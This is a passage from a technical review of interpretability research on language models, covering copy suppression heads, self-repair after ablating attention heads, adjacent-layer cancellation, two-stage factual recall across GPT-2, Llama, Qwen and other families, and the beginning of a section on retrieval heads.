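The output half of the test has been run on Llama. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculated what every head writes in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and GPT-2 xl. They checked the heads for 20 relations, such as copying a name or going from a country to its capital, and for the suppressing version of each. They counted a head as implementing a relation, or suppressing it, if it did so for at least 15% of the word pairs.

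Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed for at least one relation suppressed tokens. This range includes heads that don't perform copy suppression, such as one that suppresses "Paris" after attending to "France". Elhelo and Geva didn't analyse the query and key weights, so their results can't show whether a head attends to a token because the model is about to predict it.

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) provides some evidence from Llama 2 chat models, using prompts that ask for a fact but forbid a particular word. The heads that did most to suppress the forbidden word attended to it more when it was the right answer, as copy suppression predicts. In the 13B model, however, the top head gave the word 40.2% of its attention on average and the second only 1.04%, so they probably don't work in the same way. The suppression could also come from the instruction not to use the word, rather than from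 a general tendency to suppress copying.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies models from all four families on a true-or-false task. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict, and some later components oppose it. Of 81 later components, 52 supported the verdict less, or opposed it more, as the signal from those neurons grew. This resembles the suppression step, but the paper's four featured examples are MLP neurons, which can't attend to earlier tokens. The result shows that models in these families contain components that oppose the model's own predictions, a broader category than copy suppression.

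These families use rotary position encoding, so a researcher would have to repeat the original attention test at several distances between the two tokens. The researcher can avoid this repetition by strengthening a prediction and measuring the head's attention, a method that works with any position encoding.

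## Self-repair after a component is removed

When a researcher ablates a name mover head in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 has a weaker prediction to suppress, so it suppresses less. As a result, the correct name's lead shrinks by less than the name mover had contributed to it. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss from an ablation. Self-repair makes replication harder because a head that contributes a lot to a new model's prediction can look unimportant when ablated.

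*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the removed attention head's direct effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit, excluding its influence through later components.

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

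Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text brings the direct effect down to about zero, so the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The result can be negative for a head with a positive direct effect, which means later components did worse without the head.

### Name movers and their backups

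Wang and colleagues came across the first known case in the name task, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small reduces the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether these heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while freezing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits.

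Negative heads, which lower the logit of the right answer, also do part of the repair. McDougall and colleagues summed the changes in each later head's contribution after the ablation and found that two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total. Negative heads attend more to a name when the name movers predict it, while backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads stop lowering the name's logit and the backup heads start copying the name.

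It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that encodes the predicted name from the name movers' output, most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must respond to some other signal.

The name "backup" may also be misleading because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also start copying names in the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that later heads do less of it when an earlier one has already done it.

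Even a new random seed can change how the repair works. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in a Stanford GPT-2 model, a head that attends equally to both names opposed the correct name less, even though it isn't a copy suppression head.

### Other models and ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model on a different task. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model from DeepMind and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. In one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Most other attention layers hardly changed, but late MLP layers, which normally lower the model's top prediction, lowered it less.

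For most layers and on most prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect alone would suggest. The damage ought to be at least that large, because ablation removes the direct effect and also stops later layers from using the layer's output.

As with copy suppression, dropout can't be necessary. DeepMind trained this model without it, and Pythia, which also had none, repairs itself too.

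Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on general text rather than single tasks, ablating one head at a time. Their models included Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, GPT-2 small and medium, and the original Llama-7B. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, because the head was most likely to be performing its usual function there. Ablating many of the later-layer heads led to self-repair.

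The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. An average over a few dozen prompts could therefore give the wrong impression of a head.

### What makes up the loss

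Some self-repair happens without any component changing its behaviour. In Pythia's parallel design, only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads in Pythia-1B.

The normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The factor shrinks to $S'$, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains:

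$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. How often the ratio exceeds 1 depends on the type of ablation. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, it was above 1 on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all tokens when they set the output to zero.

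"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" gives a very rough estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The figure comes from dividing the repair from normalisation on each token by the removed head's direct effect, capping the result between 0 and 100%, and averaging. It is therefore a share of the direct effect, not of the repair. The paper advises treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

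Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation contributes at most 4.5% in their true-or-false task on Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. Part of the gap may come from how they scored the models. They compared the logits of true and false words, and normalisation can only scale up the difference between them, which is usually smaller than the correct token's logit. They also intervened on one or two neurons instead of a whole head, which probably changes the length of the residual stream less.

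Self-repair also comes from neurons that normally counteract a head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a small number of neurons account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in the layer, compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

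The neurons that repair most vary from token to token. When head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was ablated, no single neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens. The evidence for erasure is weaker in Llama. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most typically had negative direct effects before the ablation, but in Llama-7B only the top neuron did on average.

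Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the components responsible were already opposing the ablated signal in the ordinary run. They changed the signal in steps and fitted each later component's contribution with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal distinguishing true from false is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. Lines fitted at three settings of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only after an ablation should have made the response bend away from a straight line.

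The straight line is good evidence that the repair is gradual, but a negative slope doesn't by itself show that a component opposed the verdict earlier. A backup head that contributes nothing in the ordinary run and 1 logit once the signal is gone would fit the formula with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. Many of the components that Ahmad and colleagues studied did oppose the verdict beforehand, but they had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so their result doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

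### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the name task by component. They ablated heads that attend to the right name, then measured the change in the copy suppression heads, the other heads, the MLP layers and the final normalisation. They chose the copy suppression heads by applying both of McDougall and colleagues' weight tests to a sample of 2,048 tokens. They studied GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, six Pythia models and several models from OPT, an older Meta family.

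The table shows ablations that removed similar amounts of direct contribution in four of the Pythia models. All figures are in logits. A negative loss means that the correct name's lead grew after the ablation.

| | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Repair from copy suppression heads | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Repair from other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
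| Repair from MLP layers | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repair from normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Loss in the right name's lead | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads frozen | 0.08 | −0.13 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and copy suppression heads frozen | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 1.02 |

The main source of repair is completely different in the 410M and 1B models, even though they share an architecture and training data. Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two heads per model as copy suppression heads, so any additional ones would appear under "other heads", but this counting rule seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

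Larger models also repaired less. The three smallest Pythia models ended up with a slightly bigger lead than before the ablation, while the three largest lost between 54% and 68% of what the heads had contributed. A related test on OPT models damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits and found a similar trend. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the 125M model to 98% in the 6.7B model. An ablation may therefore make the same kind of head look more important in a large model than in a small one. However, each size has only one trained model, and all of these results come from the name task.

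The next table summarises where researchers have observed each source of repair.

| Source of repair | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation amplifies what remains | small, XL | 160M to 12B | 3.1 8B | OPT; at most a small part in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral |
| Neurons or MLP layers oppose the answer less | small | 160M, 410M | 7B, Llama 3 8B | DeepMind's model, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral |
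| Copy suppression heads suppress less | small, XL | mainly 410M | 3.1 8B | OPT |
| Backup components contribute more | small, XL | 410M to 12B | 3.1 8B | OPT, DeepMind's model |

Self-repair replicates well across model families, but there is much less evidence that it works the same way in each. Researchers have documented a set of backup heads in detail only in GPT-2 small.

### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

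Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe an effect that looks similar but needs no ablation. In many models, each layer partly reverses what the layer just before it added to the residual stream. They measured this with the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs:

$$\cos(c_i, c_{i+1}) = \frac{c_i \cdot c_{i+1}}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert c_{i+1}\rVert}$$

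where $c_i$ is everything that layer $i$ adds to the stream. The cosine is 1 if the outputs point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers averaged around −0.2. Typical values ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. If two layers' outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second takes back a fifth of what the first wrote. That is far from chance, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

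The pattern appears in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Layers further apart don't generally oppose each other. Training produces the effect. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through pretraining, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the two exceptions. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2's design but, like GPT-2, has dropout after its attention and MLP layers. If a layer's output might be missing during training, it could be risky for the next layer to rely on cancelling it. This guess is reasonable, but it rests on two families that differ from the others in more than dropout. Pythia, an older family trained without dropout, would be a useful test, but it wasn't among the seven families.

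Adjacent-layer correction happens on nearly every token of an ordinary run, whereas self-repair is a change in response to an ablation. The correction comes almost entirely from the next layer, while the repair in DeepMind's model came from two layers later. The cosine used to measure correction compares whole output vectors, while self-repair concerns the logit of one token. GPT-2 has strong self-repair and no adjacent-layer correction, so the correction can't cause self-repair there.

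In other families, the two effects may still overlap. Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the next layer's opposition increased roughly linearly with it. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes added a contribution in the missing direction, especially early in the network. This looks a lot like self-repair, though they caution that a separate mechanism could be responsible.

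### Testing a head that seems not to matter

Removing a head from a new model may have little effect because the head does nothing or because other components compensate. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.80 logits to the correct name's lead, and the lead grew slightly. When they froze the components that had responded, removing the heads reduced the lead by 0.73 logits. Without this second test, a replication would have missed the heads' causal role.

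The same problem may explain why Xu's ablation of name movers in Pythia 1B did no harm. Gupta and colleagues also saw the correct name's lead grow after ablation in this model, by 0.23 logits. Freezing the head that did most of the repair barely helped to expose a loss, probably because the copy suppression heads then compensated. A loss of 0.82 logits appeared only when that head and the copy suppression heads were both frozen. Xu's name movers could also contribute to the task, with other heads compensating when they are removed. This is only a guess because the two studies chose their heads differently, but repeating Xu's ablation with the later heads frozen would test it.

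Freezing requires knowing which components to freeze. Gong and colleagues find candidates by ablating every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set of heads, $\mathcal{S}$. Each candidate $u$ gets the score

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}$ is the change when $\mathcal{S}$ is already gone, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. An irrelevant head has little effect either time. A backup head has little effect at first and a large one once the main heads are missing.

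In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues first removed three unrelated heads, which did similar damage to the model, so the score doesn't just pick out heads that matter more in any damaged model.

The evidence from other families is weaker. Gong and colleagues tried the method on induction heads in eight models with six architectures. In all eight models, adding the heads it selected improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did, but it beat adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

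A check that takes less compute is to compare a head's ablation effect with its direct effect, since a large direct effect and a small ablation effect suggest repair. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation. They don't think self-repair invalidates most circuit searches, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out after partial repair. The risk of missing a head is greatest when its importance is borderline, and on narrow tasks where repair can be complete.

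Direct effects don't capture the contribution of heads that work through other heads. An S-inhibition head changes where the name movers attend and may add almost nothing directly to the correct name's logit. To measure such a head's contribution, a researcher would have to freeze later components other than the name movers or ablate several heads together. The later name movers have to stay free to respond, because freezing them would also block the S-inhibition head's normal effect.

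## Two-stage factual recall

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to get a fact from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. According to the standard account, this takes two stages. Early MLP layers add facts about Beats Music to the residual stream at the end of the name, and later attention heads extract the one needed to complete the prompt. Researchers developed this account by studying GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They have since found evidence for the first stage in several other model families, but a study of 17 models concluded that Qwen relies more on attention at a point where the others rely on MLPs.

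### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Work on factual recall divides a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The account has three steps:

1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, attention brings in information from "Beats". Early MLP layers then add many facts about the company, including its owner.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final token, "by".
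3. In later layers, attention heads at "by" attend to "Music" and bring back only the owner.

Step 1 is the enrichment stage and step 3 is the extraction stage. Step 2 tells the model which fact to extract.

The evidence for the first stage began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It runs the model three times. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The third run is also corrupted, except that it restores one activation to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that activation $h$ is

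$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

where $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}(o)$ is its probability once $h$ is clean again.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a single attention or MLP layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP layers but only 1.6 for attention layers, though attention mattered more at the final token.

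They then ran a severing test, which restores the residual stream at one layer but freezes that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Clean activations in the lowest layers lost their effect under this test, so they must normally work through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention instead made much less difference.

### What enrichment adds and extraction takes

Causal tracing finds important activations but does not show what they contain. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined those contents in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model.

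"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applied the logit lens at the last subject token and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

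For the other two steps, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to particular words, a method they call attention knockout. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the subject's facts do.

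To find where extraction happens, Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's output at the final token into vocabulary scores. In GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so the attention layers weren't just copying the most prominent token there. Giving the attention layers subject activations from early layers, before enrichment had finished, reduced extraction by up to 50%.

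Even in the original models, attention heads seem to store some facts as well as move facts stored in MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's value and output weights already mapped a token of the subject to the answer. Attention layers showed no extraction for about a third of the prompts.

### Seventeen models and one apparent exception

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran related tests on 17 models: five from the GPT group (four GPT-2 models and GPT-J), three from Llama 3, five from Qwen2.5 and four that DeepSeek released. They used 100 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that the models answered correctly, and added the same level of noise to the subject. All three tests concern the last subject token.

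The first was the restoration test from causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the large effects were in early MLP layers, as the standard account predicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, early attention layers also had large effects. Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly these effects were spread over the layers with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

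$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the effect of layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 if all layers contribute equally and close to 1 if one layer contributes everything. The attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer in both Qwen-based models but was more evenly spread across layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama.

In the second test, severing, the researchers froze the attention layer and the MLP layer with the most concentrated effects in each model and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared.

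| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the third test, the researchers set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, then checked how many of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. They accepted close matches in meaning, such as "laptop" for "computer", because larger models may phrase an answer differently. Knocking out early MLP layers caused a substantial drop in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Knocking out early attention also caused a substantial drop in the two Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues plot these results as curves without percentages, so it's hard to say how much more attention matters than the MLPs.

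They conclude that Qwen stores and recalls facts mainly in early attention layers, but their fuller results support a weaker claim. In the restoration test, both attention and MLP layers contribute across the Qwen models, and GPT-2 Large also shows a clear early attention effect. In the knockout test, Llama-3.2-3B depends on early attention, while Llama-3.1-8B depends on early MLPs. The 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model depends on both, and the 7-billion-parameter one gives inconsistent results.

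### Why the tests disagree about Qwen

In the severing test, Qwen behaves like Llama. Freezing Qwen's fourth attention layer removed 8% of the effect, far less than expected if that layer held most of the facts. GPT-2 XL, the standard example of recall through MLPs, loses the most when attention is severed.

Choe and colleagues attribute the low figure to attention having other routes for the same information, and they trust the knockout more. They're probably right to distrust severing here, but there is a simpler reason. The test restores "Music" while "Beats" stays noisy, so attention at "Music" can gather only noise from "Beats". Freezing that attention would cause little loss even if gathering the name were essential. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against a role for attention in Qwen.

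After the knockout, a drop in words related to the subject could mean that the model has lost its facts about Beats Music, no longer recognises the name, or can't process text properly. The layer 0 head that Venkatesh ablated in the larger Qwen2.5 models gives some reason to suspect the last of these. Repeating the knockout on a task that needs no stored facts would help to separate these possibilities. Later components can also compensate for a knockout, perhaps more in some models than in others.

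The intervention sizes aren't comparable either, because five layers are 31% of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B, 18% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10% in GPT-2 XL.

An early attention effect also appears outside Qwen. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention at the last subject token was more important in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both from EleutherAI, than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the subject's name more quickly, although they also thought the attention weights might store facts. But depth alone can't be the explanation, because, as Choe and colleagues point out, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.2-3B also have few layers and show no clear attention effect in the restoration test.

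Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues examined GPT-J more closely in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Restoring early attention had a strong effect, but severing attention barely changed the results, while severing the MLPs changed them a lot in layers 3 to 8. They concluded that early attention assembles the name and the MLPs recall the facts. The same split in Qwen would explain its restoration results without changing the two-stage account. But their argument relies partly on the severing test, which probably underestimates attention in GPT-J for the same reason as in Qwen.

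Choe and colleagues tested a version of this idea by repeating the restoration test with single-token subjects. Qwen still had a stronger early attention effect than GPT-2 XL, so joining the pieces of a name can't be the whole explanation. But a token also attends to itself, and the restored attention output may only carry the identity of a word that the noise had hidden, which would still be different from storing facts about it.

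The DeepSeek result adds little evidence of replication across families. DeepSeek made the model by fine-tuning Qwen weights on outputs from its larger R1 model, so it counts as part of the Qwen lineage. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B shows early MLP effects, as the original Llama does. The pattern seems to come from the base model and survive distillation. The 17 models represent at most four families, and DeepSeek trained none of the models from scratch.

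The paper's suggestion that architecture causes the difference is also uncertain. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of them predicted where the effect appeared. For example, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention. Qwen's training data also differs from that of the other models, and this comparison can't rule it out as the cause.

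### Very large activations and attention biases

A few entries of the residual stream can become hundreds of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), tokens with these massive activations attract a lot of attention and add nearly the same vector to later tokens every time, much like a bias term. Disturbing the activations might harm a model's predictions in general, and a researcher using causal tracing could mistake that harm for a loss of factual knowledge.

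Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that these activations emerge in a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The latter is close to Choe and colleagues' fourth layer, which may not be a coincidence. Qwen's tokenizer adds no start token, so if a prompt begins with "Beats Music", the large activation falls on "Beats", and noise on the subject could disturb it.

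There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. For a subject of two or more tokens, the large activation is on the first token, but the attention effect is on the last. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), over 98% of vocabulary items develop such activations when they come first, so a noisy embedding might well develop one too. Shi and colleagues also trace these activations mainly to the MLP, not to attention. GPT-2 normally has no start token either, and it has these activations from layer 2, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), yet GPT-2 XL shows the standard MLP pattern. The explanation is more plausible for prompts that begin with a single-token subject, where the first and last subject tokens are the same.

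The matching layer number may also mean very little, because Meng and colleagues' original method restores ten layers of attention at once. If Choe and colleagues kept that setting, a peak at the fourth layer would reflect the combined effect of most of the first ten layers.

Attention biases are another possibility. Qwen2.5 adds learned constants to its queries, keys and values, while Llama 3 does not. With a value bias $b_V$, a head's output at position $i$ becomes

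$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O(W_V x_j + b_V) = W_O W_V\sum_j A_{ij}x_j + W_O b_V$$

because the attention shares $A_{ij}$ add up to 1. The last term is the same for every prompt, with or without noise, so restoring a clean activation doesn't change it. It can't explain the restoration result. But setting the output to zero removes it, which could exaggerate the damage in the knockout test. Replacing the output with its average would keep it.

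Query and key biases could affect both tests by changing where a head attends. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that adding a separate learned key to each head draws attention away from the first token, although Qwen's biases modify existing keys instead of adding one. GPT-2 also has query, key and value biases, so their presence alone doesn't predict Qwen's pattern. Choe and colleagues tested neither large activations nor biases. Qwen2.5 has these biases and Qwen3 doesn't, so running the same restoration and knockout tests on both would be a useful first check.

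### Later tests in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mixtral

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated causal tracing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, where the effect came mainly from the MLPs, and a later site at the answer position, where it came mainly from attention. Qwen and Dream also had a secondary early attention effect.

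This is the most direct check on the Qwen exception. It confirms that early attention contributes in Qwen, and contradicts the claim that it contributes more than the MLPs. It also uses many more facts, at least 676 for Qwen compared with Choe and colleagues' 100. To compare models, Park and Jo divided the indirect effect by the probability lost to noise:

$$\frac{\text{IE}}{P(o) - P_*(o)}$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run. A full recovery scores 100%.

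They split each model's facts into three groups by how confident the model was. Peak recovery at the early site ranged across the groups from 65% to 86% in Llama and from 69% to 77% in Qwen. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, 17–31% in LLaDA and 34–53% in Dream, but peaked in the same region. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it is a useful additional case. Dream started from Qwen2.5 weights, which probably explains why it shares Qwen's attention effect.

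Choe and colleagues advise targeting attention when editing facts in Qwen. Park and Jo instead edited early-to-middle MLP layers in Dream, and the model gave the new answer 93–95% of the time, so the advice looks unnecessary, at least for a model with Qwen's weights. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that edits can also succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little, so Park and Jo's result doesn't prove that the facts were in the layers they edited.

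*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) reproduced the severing test in Gemma-2-2B. The gap between severing the MLPs and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10 of 26, which again supports early enrichment through MLPs. The paper also edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The MLP features that disappeared after the edit were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25. This fits a later stage that reads out the answer, but it is a single example and doesn't show whether attention extracted the answer.

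*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested the final token in two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers added noise to the subject, then restored the combined output of the experts (the small MLPs) in one layer. In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 of 48 increased the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 0.90 logits on held-out prompts, and one expert accounted for about half of this increase. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 of 32 increased the lead by 0.46 logits, and the effect came from the pair of experts the model had selected, not from either one in particular.

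These results show that MLPs at the final token contribute to the answer, as some did in GPT-2 XL. These MLPs might extract the fact themselves or amplify one that attention has already moved to that token. Lu and colleagues didn't test attention heads, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

| Study | Models beyond the original two | Stage tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
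| Choe and colleagues | GPT-2 (other sizes), Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and distilled models | Enrichment | Early MLPs in most GPT and Llama models; early attention and MLPs in Qwen |
| Park and Jo | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, LLaDA, Dream | Enrichment, plus the location of the later site | Early MLPs in all four; late attention |
| Friedman and Song | Gemma 2 2B | Enrichment | Strongest role for MLPs in layers 3 to 10 |
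| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3 30B, Mixtral 8x7B | Final token, MLP experts only | Experts help restore the answer |

Both the existence and the causal role of the enrichment stage replicate in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, though it is unresolved how much early attention adds in Qwen. The stage's position is also fairly consistent. The effect of the MLPs peaks about 35% of the way through the layers in GPT-2 XL, and they matter most between 11% and 29% in GPT-J and between 12% and 38% in Gemma 2 2B. The ranges are broad partly because the method often restores ten layers together.

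The internal details of the two stages are less certain. Restoring an MLP output can recover the right answer even if that output doesn't contain the wide range of facts that Geva and colleagues saw at the subject. Park and Jo found a late attention site in Llama and Qwen that is consistent with the extraction stage, but they didn't block attention from the final token to the subject or check whether individual heads wrote the answer. Elhelo and Geva found heads in Llama 3.1, Pythia and Phi-2 whose weights map words to related words, so suitable components exist outside the original models. Applying Geva and colleagues' attention knockout to those heads would test whether a model uses them to extract facts that early MLPs have added.

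## Retrieval heads

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to recall the answer from its weights. When the answer is somewhere in a long prompt, the model has to find it and copy it, and a small set of attention heads seems to do much of this retrieval. A retrieval head is an attention head that attends to the token the model is copying from a long context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and looked for them in four model families, so the original study already contained a cross-family replication.

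### Scoring a head on copying

The test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. At each step of the model's answer, a head gets credit if the new token belongs to the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which the head gets credit:

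$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ attends to as the model copies them.

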